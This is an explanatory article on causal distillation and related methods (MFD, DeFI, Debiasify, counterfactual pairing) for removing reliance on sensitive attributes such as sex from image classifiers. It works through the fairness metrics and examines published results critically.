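# Causal distillation for debiasing image classifiers: how it works and whether its gains hold on harder images

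## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on a sensitive attribute?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as blond or not blond, smiling or not smiling, pneumonia or no pneumonia. It learns from pictures labelled by people, and training makes it rely on whatever in those pictures helps predict the label. Sometimes that includes a person's sex, age or skin colour. Causal distillation is a family of training methods meant to prevent the classifier from relying on such attributes. A teacher, which may be another network, a person or an automatic judge, guides the classifier. Reasoning about what causes what in the images is used to choose which part of the teacher's knowledge to pass on.

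The target is the label to predict, and a sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that the prediction should not depend on. Deciding which characteristics are sensitive is only partly a technical matter. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, point out that a zip code can stand in for ethnicity and may then need the same protection, while ethnicity itself matters in medical diagnosis wherever genetic predisposition does. So it is not always wrong for a classifier to use ethnicity. It is easier to object to a classifier that uses sex to decide whether someone is blond.

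### A thousand faces

Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognise blond hair from 1,000 photographs: 480 of blond women, 20 of blond men, 20 of women who are not blond and 480 of men who are not blond. The classifier could label 960 of them correctly without using the hair at all, by answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man.

This sex rule has an overall accuracy of 96%, but its accuracy varies across the four combinations of target and attribute, called groups. It is 100% for blond women and non-blond men, and 0% for blond men and non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies, is therefore 0%. Average group accuracy (AGA), their unweighted mean, is 50%, the same as random guessing.

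Two more measures deal with fairness directly, and Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, give formulas for both. The equalized-odds disparity (DEO) compares the sexes among people with the same true label. Take the blond people only, and work out how often the classifier answers "blond" for the women and how often for the men. Do the same among the people who are not blond. DEO is the larger of the two gaps. With Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the sensitive attribute:

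DEO = max over y, y′ of | P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y) |

The sex rule classifies all of the blond women and none of the blond men as blond, so its DEO is 100 points, the worst possible value.

Counterfactual disparity (CD) concerns individuals instead. Edit a photograph so that the person's sex changes, along with anything that sex itself causes, and leave everything else alone. CD is the share of photographs for which the predicted label changes:

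CD = average over images of 1[Ŷ(edited image) ≠ Ŷ(original image)]

The sex rule gives a different answer every time, so its CD is 100%.

Two other imaginary classifiers are useful for comparison with this one. The first uses hair and gets 90% right in each group, with mistakes unrelated to sex. The second labels everyone "blond".

| Measure | Sex rule | Hair rule | Always "blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
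| Accuracy | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Average group accuracy | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| DEO (lower is better) | 100 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| CD (lower is better) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If classifiers are compared by accuracy alone, the sex rule ranks first. DEO and CD alone can't be used to tell a decent classifier from a useless one, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer gets a perfect fairness score on both. A fairness figure is therefore close to worthless without an accuracy figure. Figures for small groups are also unstable. In a test set with 20 blond men, the result for one photograph changes that group's accuracy by five points.

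### Why ordinary training finds the shortcut

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data and includes no fairness measure. Papers call it empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training, and Jung and colleagues call it "Scratch". A network that has learned the sex rule misclassifies only 40 of the thousand faces, and a large network can memorise those 40 photographs. Its training error then drops to zero, but it still applies the rule to every new face.

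Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to pick up the simple one. The held-out test data usually contain the same imbalance as the training data, so the classifier scores well on them and fails only when it is given images in which the cue is missing or reversed. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs.

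A feature that predicts the target in the training data without determining it is called spurious. Sex is a spurious feature in the thousand faces. The copyright tag is also spurious, though it isn't a personal characteristic. Many causal distillation methods target spurious features in general, and a method's success in removing a copyright tag is at best indirect evidence about whether it can remove sex.

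Two well-known remedies need no teacher and are the usual baselines. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that has the highest, so a network can no longer do well while misclassifying the 40 people in the two smallest groups. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small set with equally many images from each group. In the invented data, that set could hold at most 80 photographs, because two of the groups have only 20 each. Both remedies need images labelled by group, and Delzer and Bender stress that such labels are rare in practice.

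### The images researchers test on

Four public data sets come up again and again.

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The invented example is modeled on this task, in which blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs.

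Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is much smaller, with about 13,000 photographs of well-known people collected from the web. Jung and colleagues use it to predict whether a person is smiling, again with sex as the sensitive attribute.

UTKFace has about 20,000 faces labelled by gender, age and ethnicity, and researchers often skew it on purpose. For example, *SHaSaM* (2026), a paper on fair recognition of facial attributes, uses gender as the target and builds training sets in which one sensitive group has two, three or four times as many men as women, while the other group has the opposite ratio.

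Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for their work on Group DRO by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The target is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the background matches the type in 95% of the training images. Researchers can use Waterbirds to test whether a method can remove a spurious feature, but not whether it treats people fairly, because the dataset contains no people.

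Real classifiers are less extreme than the sex rule, but their results are still concerning. Jung and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CelebA that reached 95.53% accuracy with a DEO of 47.10 points. Their ordinary network on LFW reached 90.85% accuracy with a DEO of only 7.66 points. But CD was lower on CelebA, where editing the person's sex changed 10.26% of the predictions, than on LFW, where it changed 18.06%. This is partly because DEO measures group fairness and CD measures counterfactual fairness. A classifier can even learn to ignore the edited attribute and remain unfair to groups.

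### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

CD depends on the phrase "anything that sex itself causes", which has no meaning without a statement of what causes what. A structural causal model provides that statement as a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an equation determines each variable from the variables with arrows into it, plus some background chance. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025), a paper on bias in prediction from images, writes each variable as v = f(parents of v, u), where u stands for everything the diagram leaves out.

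An image's label is one of its causes, since a photograph of a dog looks the way it does because of the dog. The classifier works backwards, from effect to cause. Kavak and colleagues give the example of cats photographed mostly outdoors and dogs mostly indoors. The animal and the surroundings both shape the picture, and a network trained in the ordinary way will use both, although only the animal's effect on the picture is worth relying on.

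A small causal diagram for faces, close to the one Jung and colleagues use, has four variables: hair colour (the target), visible sex characteristics such as a beard or jaw shape (the sensitive attribute), hair length, and the image. Each of the first three has an arrow into the image. Hair length is correlated with the sex characteristics, but neither causes the other, so there is no arrow between them. Adding a common cause with an arrow into each, such as the person's sex together with the grooming customs attached to it, would account for the correlation.

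A common cause of this sort is called a confounder. The path from the sex characteristics back up to the common cause, down to hair length and into the image is a backdoor path. Such a path starts with an arrow pointing into the variable whose effect is being studied, and it carries correlation that this variable did not produce. Some authors use "confounder" more loosely. Delzer and Bender apply it to any feature that correlates with the label, including watermarks, whether or not it is a common cause.

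An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a and removes the arrows into A from the causal graph. If we instead select photographs of people with feminine features, those people also tend to have long hair, because a backdoor path connects the features to hair length. Intervening on the features leaves hair length unchanged.

A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular case. To find the counterfactual for a photograph, we keep all the background values that produced it, change the sensitive attribute, and work out the new image from the equations. Under the diagram above, the counterfactual version of a long-haired blond woman is a long-haired blond man. Someone who believes that hair length is an effect of sex would add an arrow to the diagram, and the counterfactual man would then have short hair. The two diagrams give different edited images and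 can give different values of CD for the same classifier. We can't tell from photographs alone which diagram is right, so every CD figure depends on a causal assumption. It also depends on the practical assumption that the images are edited correctly. Nobody has the true equations for a face, so researchers use image-editing software instead, which may change more than it should.

There is also a way to handle a confounder without editing anything. Go back to the thousand faces and suppose that 450 of the 500 women and 50 of the 500 men have long hair, and that within each sex hair length has nothing to do with hair colour. Of the 500 long-haired people, 434 are then blond, or 86.8%. Of the 500 short-haired people, 66 are, or 13.2%. Length looks like a superb predictor of blondness. Now treat sex as the confounder and average over it in fixed proportions, half women and half men, for both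 hair lengths. The result is ½ × 96% + ½ × 4% = 50% for long hair and the same 50% for short hair, and the apparent effect of length is gone. This is backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values z of the confounder

The everyday calculation differs from the adjustment only in using P(z | x), the mix of women and men among long-haired people, instead of P(z), the mix in the whole set. The adjustment is valid only if the chosen confounder closes every backdoor path and is not an effect of x. These conditions are easy to meet with four labelled variables, but assuming they hold for the features inside a neural network is a much stronger assumption.

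### How one network teaches another

Knowledge distillation began as a way to make networks smaller and had no connection to fairness. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and those proportions show how the network generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

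A classifier produces a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues add a temperature T to that step:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the usual formula. Higher temperatures flatten the result. If a teacher gives "blond" a score of 4 and "not blond" a score of 0, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8% at T = 1, but 73.1% and 26.9% at T = 4. The student, the network in training, has to match these softened outputs at the same temperature, and it also has to predict the true labels at the normal temperature. Its loss is a weighted sum:

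L = w · H(true label, student at T = 1) + (1 − w) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The gradients from the softened term scale roughly as 1/T², so multiplying that term by T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly the same when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's outputs.

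On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs, softened with a temperature of 20. In a second experiment, the small network's training images included no 3s. After a correction to one parameter that controls how readily it predicts a 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the large network's softened outputs for other digits.

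That result is both encouraging and worrying for debiasing. A teacher's softened outputs can carry knowledge that the student's own data do not contain, but nothing in the loss separates useful knowledge from bias. Suppose a teacher gives a blond woman a 98% probability of being blond and a blond man 60%, even though both photographs have the same true label. A student that matches these probabilities learns to treat being male as evidence against being blond.

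A student can copy the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs. Features are the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, and the student usually learns to match them through a penalty on the squared distance between the two networks' lists. Some methods match maps of the image regions that most influence each network. Features hold more detail than a final probability, which is a single number per photograph when there are only two classes, so the student can learn much more from them but can also pick up more of the teacher's bias.

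In a looser form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's judgements instead of copying its numerical outputs. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Software edits a training image, and a teacher, possibly a human, judges whether the edit changed the feature that determines the label. If it did not, the edited image is added to the training set under its original label, and the student learns to disregard whatever the edit altered. CFKD shares with Hinton's distillation only the idea of a teacher guiding a student.

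### What the name covers

Distillation offers a rich training signal that can keep a classifier accurate, but it does not filter out bias. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023), students trained by standard distillation on biased data often did worse on the worst-served group than debiased models with no teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distillation can even amplify a student's reliance on spurious features. A causal diagram specifies which influences a prediction should not have, but it does not provide a training signal. Causal distillation combines the two by using the diagram to filter what the student learns from the teacher.

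That description fits a family of methods rather than a single agreed algorithm. Some average a teacher's features over a photograph and an edited copy of it, some rely on a judge, as CFKD does, and some apply backdoor adjustment to what the teacher passes on. In *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information*, Zapzalka and Makar (2026) instead train a teacher on extra information available only during training, so that its predictions do not depend on a shortcut nobody has identified. They then distil it into a student that needs only easily collected inputs.

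"Causal distillation" has other meanings in other research. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) train a small language model to reproduce the cause-and-effect structure inside a larger one, so "causal" refers to how the larger model works, not to the data. *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) combines several recommendation models to estimate how a user's past behaviour affects their next choice, then compresses them into one model for speed.

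The closest use in image classification is in Giakoumoglou and Stathaki's *Invariant Causal Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2024). They call the method "Invariant Causal Distillation" in a follow-up, *Distilling Invariant Representations with Dual Augmentation* (2024), which Giakoumoglou has since withdrawn. The method assumes that every image arises from content, which determines the label, and an independent style, which does not. One part of the loss pulls the student's and the teacher's features for the same image together and pushes the features of different images apart. A second part penalises any remaining difference between the two networks' distributions of features. They reported better accuracy than standard distillation on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two general collections of labelled objects and animals, but did not test the method on any sensitive attribute.

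Causal distillation as it stands would probably not help with a sensitive attribute. Its derivation assumes that the teacher already captures content and ignores style, and it attributes any disagreement between teacher and student on the same image to style. Hair colour and sex are strongly associated in the thousand faces, so a teacher trained on those photographs in the ordinary way would have learned to predict hair colour from sex. The method would treat that rule as content and pass it on to the student.

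## Can a student network be fairer than the teacher it copies?

A student can sometimes be fairer than its teacher, even when nothing filters what the teacher passes on. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) trained a large network to tell from CelebA photographs whether a person is smiling, then trained a smaller one from it by ordinary distillation. The sensitive attribute was CelebA's "Young" label. The small network had a DEO of 6.11 points when trained without a teacher and 4.98 when distilled at temperature 10, still slightly above the large network's 4.69. But the student was fairer than the teacher on demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier predicts "smiling" in each group, regardless of whether the people are smiling. The gap was 8.86 points for the student and 9.41 for the teacher.

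Those differences are small, and the teacher in that experiment was already fairer than the student would have been alone. In *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that copying a badly biased teacher's outputs made the student slightly more accurate but slightly less fair on all three of their datasets. To address this, they proposed MMD-based Fair Distillation (MFD), which they described as the first method to use distillation to improve both accuracy and fairness. Lead author Sangwon Jung later co-led the work on counterfactual fairness that supplied the definitions of DEO and CD.

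### One target for every group

MFD is meant for a classifier that is already in use and turns out to be unfair. Retraining it from scratch with a fairness constraint discards everything it has learned, including the useful part. For example, a network that predicts attractiveness partly from skin colour may also have learned a good deal about the shapes of faces. Nobody can tell which features hold the useful knowledge and which hold the bias, so MFD works with whole distributions of features.

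It compares them by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Think of the features that a network computes for all blond women as one cloud of points, and those for all blond men as another. MMD looks for the function whose average differs most between the two clouds, p and q:

MMD(p, q) = sup over f in F of ( E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(z)] )

F is a set of functions of limited size (the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) built from a measure of similarity k, called a kernel. Nobody has to carry out the search, because the squared value depends only on similarities between pairs of points:

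MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ come from p, and z and z′ come from q. MMD is large when the points within each cloud resemble one another more than they resemble the points in the other cloud. MFD uses the Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

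Deka and Sutherland (2022) explain in *MMD-B-Fair* that, with this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose two blond women have features 0 and 2, and two blond men both have 1. The averages are equal, but with σ = 1 the mean similarity is 0.57 among the women (counting each point's similarity to itself), 1 among the men and 0.61 across the sexes, so MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35.

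MFD adds up such distances over every label y and every sensitive group a:

L_MFD = Σ_y Σ_a MMD²( teacher's features for label y, student's features for label y and group a )

Total loss = cross-entropy on the true labels + (λ/2) · L_MFD

The method compares the student's features for each group with the teacher's features pooled across groups. In the invented example of a thousand faces, it would pass a batch of photographs through the biased teacher and pool the teacher's features for blond people, men and women together. It would then pass the same batch through the student and measure how far the student's features for blond women and for blond men each lie from that pool. After doing the same for people who are not blond, it would add the four squared distances and adjust the student to reduce the total along with its classification error.

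Each batch holds equal numbers from every combination of label and group. Otherwise, the blond pool would be 96% women, and the "common" target would mostly reflect women. This balancing requires repetition, because the same 20 blond men must fill a quarter of every batch. Jung, Lee and colleagues applied the penalty to the features just before the last layer and gave the teacher and student the same architecture.

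### Why this should help both fairness and accuracy

Two short proofs support the design. The one about fairness is essentially geometry. If two points both lie close to a third, they can't lie far from each other, and the same holds for distributions under MMD. For |A| sensitive groups and any label y:

Σ_a MMD²(teacher_y, student_a,y) ≥ (1 / 2|A|) · Σ_a,a′ MMD²(student_a,y, student_a′,y)

So the loss is an upper bound on the differences between the student's groups. If the loss reaches zero, blond women and blond men have the same distribution of features in the student. Because the last layer receives only these features, it must then predict "blond" equally often for both groups.

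The other proof shows that the loss also bounds the distance between the teacher's overall distribution of features and the student's. This is the distillation half of the argument, and it establishes only that the student comes to resemble the teacher. Experiments are needed to show that this resemblance makes the student more accurate.

The loss doesn't quite make group-specific features "wash out" and leave the common ones, which is the stated rationale for pooling. Suppose the teacher gives a feature the value 0 for blond women and 2 for blond men. The pool is then half zeros and half twos, not all ones, and a student can match it perfectly by assigning 0 to half of the blond women and 2 to the other half, and doing the same for blond men. The feature remains but no longer distinguishes the sexes among blond people, which is sufficient for equalized odds.

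### What MFD achieved in 2021

CIFAR-10S contains small images of ten kinds of object. In five of the classes 80% of the training images are grey, and in the other five 80% are in colour, so the "sensitive attribute" is colour rather than a human trait. The UTKFace task was to sort faces into three age bands, with ethnicity (four groups) as the sensitive attribute. On CelebA the target was the label "Attractive" and the sensitive attribute was gender. All three test sets were balanced across groups. DEO here is the largest accuracy gap between groups on any one class, which is the same as the earlier definition when there are two classes.

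| Accuracy (%) / DEO (points) | CIFAR-10S | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ordinary training | 79.62 / 31.32 | 74.54 / 39.25 | 78.33 / 21.81 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.34 / 34.12 | 76.17 / 41.25 | 78.64 / 22.54 |
| Balanced sampling only | 82.69 / 7.13 | 75.23 / 38.50 | 79.67 / 5.22 |
| MFD without a teacher | 82.45 / 6.18 | 72.42 / 35.00 | 79.84 / 2.98 |
| MFD | 82.77 / 6.08 | 74.69 / 28.50 | 80.15 / 5.86 |

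A student can be fairer than its teacher, as MFD students were on every dataset, with no loss of accuracy. It is much less clear that the teacher causes the improvement. Balanced sampling, which MFD also uses, accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10S and by itself gives a slightly lower DEO than MFD on CelebA. The version without a teacher, which pulls the student's groups towards one another, has about half of MFD's DEO on CelebA. The teacher clearly helps only on UTKFace, where MFD is 2.27 points more accurate than the teacherless version and has a DEO 6.5 points lower. Even there, MFD's 0.15-point gain in accuracy over ordinary training is well within the variation between runs.

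A further experiment varied how skewed the teacher's training data were while keeping the student's data fixed. The student's DEO hardly changed. Jung, Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that MFD can extract the common features even from a heavily biased teacher. But we would also expect little change if the student's fairness came mostly from the sampling and the alignment rather than the teacher.

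Two problems make the exact figures less reliable. Training lowered the learning rate whenever the loss on the test set stopped improving, so the test images had some influence on training. For some rival methods on CelebA, the published average gap over the classes is also larger than the published maximum gap, which is impossible.

The experiment closest to the later causal methods was a preliminary one by Jung, Lee and colleagues. They trained an unbiased teacher on both a colour and a grey copy of every CIFAR-10 image, then had a student match the mean of the teacher's feature vectors for the two copies. This gave the lowest DEO of the four arrangements they tried, whereas a student that matched the same teacher's features for the original picture alone stayed badly biased. A grey copy is in effect a perfect counterfactual image because the conversion changes only colour, but no such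 conversion exists for changing only a person's sex in a picture of their face.

MFD itself uses no edited images and makes no causal claim. It needs labels for the target and the sensitive attribute on every training image, but not at test time. Within each class, it aligns whatever differs between the groups, such as beards or hair length, regardless of what causes the difference. This may be useful, since MFD cut DEO from 47.10 points to 19.00 when Jung, Yu and colleagues later tested it on blond hair in CelebA.

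### When aligned features do not give fair predictions

Identical features do imply equal treatment, but the argument requires the features to match exactly, and to do so on the images the classifier will process in use. Training guarantees neither condition.

A small MMD penalty does not usefully limit DEO. If every blond woman has the feature 0.01 and every blond man has −0.01, then with σ = 1, MMD² is 0.0004, which would count as success in any training run. Yet a last layer with its cut-off at 0 would label all of the women blond and none of the men, giving a DEO of 100 points. This case is extreme, because cross-entropy penalizes margins this thin.

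The width of the kernel matters too. Deka and Sutherland warn that a network trained against a single Gaussian kernel can learn to "hide" information about the group at a scale very different from the kernel's. In the earlier example of two women and two men, increasing the width σ from 1 to 10 reduces MMD² from 0.35 to 0.00007, even though their features stay the same. Deka and Sutherland therefore use a grid of widths, while MFD uses a single width set from the average squared distance between points.

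A student may also be fair on its training images but not on new ones. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that large networks trained with fairness penalties on medical and facial images tended to overfit. They met the fairness constraint on the training set but not on new images, and sometimes the disparity even grew. One penalty, which equalises the loss between groups, was an exception. MFD's results show that this failure isn't inevitable, but a network trained repeatedly on the same 20 blond men could align those 20 faces without learning anything about blond men in general.

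The choice of which images to align also matters. Matching all women to all men, regardless of hair colour, would push the classifier towards calling equal shares of both sexes blond. In the thousand faces, 96% of the women and 4% of the men are blond, so even a perfect classifier would call very different shares blond. Deka and Sutherland found that this kind of alignment works poorly when target and attribute are strongly correlated, and they switched to comparing groups within each class, as MFD does.

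*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) moves the penalty from the features to the raw class scores to make it consistent with the fairness criterion. The penalty then acts closer to the prediction, but two nearly identical sets of scores can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and give different predictions.

None of the versions of alignment corrects biased labels. Equalized odds is calculated by assuming the labels are correct, but the "Attractive" label in CelebA reflects annotators' opinions. If the annotators held women and men to different standards, a classifier could reproduce those standards exactly and have a DEO of zero.

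### A teacher that shows what to avoid

Du, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced DeFI (Decorrelating Feature Influence) in *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence*. Their method instead makes the teacher as biased as possible and trains the student to rely on different features.

The teacher is built in two stages. First, a network learns to predict the sensitive attribute while compressing each input into as many numbers as the attribute has values, which is two for a binary sex label. A second, small component then learns to predict the target from those two numbers alone. On the thousand faces, the resulting teacher would more or less follow the sex rule.

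The student then receives a penalty for relying on the same parts of the input as the teacher. DeFI measures reliance with Integrated Gradients, a technique that moves step by step from a blank input to the real one, records how strongly the output responds to each part of the input along the way, and turns the average response into a score for each part. Write I_T(x) for the teacher's list of scores on input x and I_S(x) for the student's. The penalty is their average inner product:

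L_EX = (1/N) · Σ_i ⟨ I_T(xᵢ), I_S(xᵢ) ⟩

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence about a woman who feels irritated, which a classifier has to label as angry or joyful. If the teacher gives "woman" a score of 0.9 and "irritated" 0, a student that scores each word 0.5 has an inner product of 0.45 with the teacher's scores. A student that puts all its weight on "irritated" has an inner product of 0, so its explanation is orthogonal to the teacher's.

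The loss rewards a smaller inner product, but zero is the smallest possible value only when no score is negative. That holds for DeFI's text experiments, where each word's score is the length of a vector. Where scores can be negative, the student can lower its loss below zero by using the sensitive feature in the opposite direction from the teacher, so it still depends on that feature.

A second penalty adds the teacher's log-probabilities, scaled down by a factor α, to the student's, and trains only the student to make the combination correct. Since the teacher already supplies whatever can be predicted from sex, the student gains more by learning the rest. The derivation assumes that sensitive and task-relevant features are independent once the label is known. With the penalty at full strength, the student began to discriminate against the previously favoured group, so Du and colleagues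 ended up with values of α between 0.001 and 0.06.

The tests used three tables of personal records (income, medical expenditure and reoffending) and a collection of synthetic sentences, but no images. On the medical expenditure data, DeFI reduced the racial gap in equalized odds (here the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates) from 0.243 to 0.070, while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.6%. The gender gap grew from 0.076 to 0.095. Adding a second biased teacher, for gender, reduced the gender gap to 0.036, with the racial gap at 0.076.

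The method may not transfer well to faces. In text, "woman" and "irritated" are separate words, but in an image the pixels that show long blond hair are evidence of both sex and hair colour. If the teacher recognises women partly by their hair, the penalty discourages the student from using the one region it needs to classify hair colour. DeFI requires the same labels as MFD. It is described in terms of spurious correlation, but it relies on Bayes' rule and an independence assumption, without a causal diagram or intervention.

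### A network that teaches itself

MFD and DeFI can't be used without labels for the sensitive attribute. *Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for that situation, which replaces the labels with clusters and the separate teacher with the network's own deeper layers. The method was motivated by an experiment in which Bayasi and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, froze it, and tried to predict whether the person was male from the features at each level. This was generally easier in the shallow layers, those nearer the image, than in the deep ones.

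Training begins with a few ordinary epochs in which the network has two classifiers, one on a side branch after a shallow layer and one at the end. The method then takes the images of each class and sorts their shallow features into clusters. The hope is that the clusters correspond to attributes such as sex. From there the loss looks familiar:

L_AKD = Σ_y Σ_k MMD²( deep features for label y, shallow features for label y and cluster k )

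This is MFD's loss with clusters replacing groups and the deep layer replacing the teacher. The full objective also includes the two classifiers' errors on the true labels and a term that makes their predictions more similar.

The results below are worst-group accuracies. Sex is the sensitive attribute in the three CelebA tasks, and the background is the spurious feature in Waterbirds. The Fitzpatrick dataset has 16,012 clinical photographs of skin conditions in three classes, and its sensitive attribute is skin tone, grouped into lighter and darker. ClusterFix, an earlier method, also clusters features, but uses the clusters to decide which images to weight more heavily.

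| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | ClusterFix | Group DRO | Debiasify without L_AKD | Debiasify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Wavy Hair | 38.01 | 69.92 | 66.79 | – | 80.05 |
| CelebA, Double Chin | 21.33 | 74.26 | 72.94 | 69.85 | 78.69 |
| CelebA, Wearing Necklace | 2.72 | 55.56 | 24.34 | 56.36 | 60.98 |
| Waterbirds | 73.34 | 86.61 | 85.27 | 83.29 | 87.76 |
| Fitzpatrick | 36.73 | – | 56.12 | 46.54 | 59.18 |

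The headline gain of 10.13 points on Wavy Hair is measured against ClusterFix. The gain over ordinary training is 42.04 points. Average group accuracy on the same task rose much less, from 73.10% to 80.80%, and was only 1.38 points above ClusterFix.

The explanation doesn't easily account for the fourth column of the table. Without the alignment loss, Debiasify has no clusters or groups, only two classifiers at different depths that have to agree. Yet this reduced version keeps 85% of the improvement over ordinary training on Double Chin and 92% on Wearing Necklace. Bayasi and colleagues stress how much accuracy falls when they remove the loss, but they don't explain why so much of the gain remains. The alignment loss matters more on the skin images, where the reduced version keeps less than half of the improvement.

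At least one CelebA result can't be right as published. For Brown Hair, the table lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.10% and an average group accuracy of 86.20%, but the lowest of four group accuracies can't exceed their average. The other results may well be sound, but this error affects one of the two largest claimed gains over earlier methods (8.92 points), which is a reason to wait for a replication.

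The skin result matters because it comes from photographs of real patients and concerns skin tone. Average group accuracy rose from 77.90% to 82.69%. Debiasify's clusters also worked better than the true skin-tone labels, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.64% when used in the same loss. Bayasi and colleagues suggest that the labels may be noisy. Another possibility is that the clusters, only two per class, followed something other than skin tone, such as lighting or body part. Even at its best, the classifier misclassified about two in five images in the group where it was least accurate.

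Debiasify trains without attribute labels, but its tuning may have used them. A threshold controls how many clusters it forms, and Bayasi and colleagues chose a different value for each dataset by searching for the best results. They do not state how they measured "best", but if they used worst-group accuracy, the search needed the labels. The method also makes no causal claim. It clusters images that a half-trained network represents similarly, and it has no way to determine whether what they share is a sensitive attribute, a harmless detail of the photograph or a sign of the disease.

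## Does ignoring the sensitive attribute make a classifier treat groups equally?

A classifier can ignore a person's sex and still serve one sex worse than the other. In photographs, sex correlates with other visible traits such as hair length. A classifier that uses hair length will therefore get different results for women and men, even if changing someone's beard or jaw would never change its answer. In work first presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Jung and colleagues measured this effect on real faces and then designed a form of causal distillation to address it. Their method starts from a causal diagram, whereas MFD and Debiasify align groups without modeling why the groups differ.

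### Editing sex in real photographs

Measuring counterfactual disparity (CD) requires pairs of images that differ only in sex and in whatever sex causes. Such pairs cannot be photographed, so Jung and colleagues made them by editing the test photographs of CelebA and LFW. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The instructions were "turn the woman into a man" and the reverse.

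They edited 720 CelebA photographs and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers from every combination of target and sex. That makes 180 CelebA photographs per combination, which is also the number of blond men that *ExMap* (2024), a paper on group robustness, counts in the CelebA test set. They therefore probably used every photograph of a blond man in that set.

Many of the edits were poor. Five annotators marked each pair "correct" or "incorrect", using guidelines based on nine features: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. Pairs with at least three "correct" votes stayed in, which left 230 for the new CelebA-CF test set and 144 for LFW-CF. On CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs show a woman edited to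 look like a man.

Five other annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.52% of the CelebA pairs and 98.61% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 95.98% of the CelebA pairs and 93.75% of the LFW pairs. The few per cent of faulty edits matter when CD is low. If an edit also turns blond hair brown, an accurate classifier should change its answer, but CD will count that change as a fault.

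### Passing one test and failing the other

There are two obvious ways to train on edited images. One is to add them to the training set under their original labels. The other is counterfactual pairing (CP), which penalises the network whenever it responds differently to the two versions of a photograph:

L_CP = (1/N) · Σ ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖²

Here x is the original, x′ is the edited copy and f(x) is the network's list of raw class scores. Training adds the penalty to the usual classification error.

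Pairing reduced CD, as intended, but increased the equalized-odds disparity (DEO) on both datasets. On CelebA, where the target is blond hair, CD fell from 10.26% to 2.53% while DEO rose from 47.10 points to 51.01. On LFW, where the target is smiling, CD fell from 18.06% to 9.20% while DEO rose from 7.66 points to 8.74. Adding the edited images to the training set more than halved CD on CelebA, to 4.65%, but lowered DEO only slightly, to 44.71 points.

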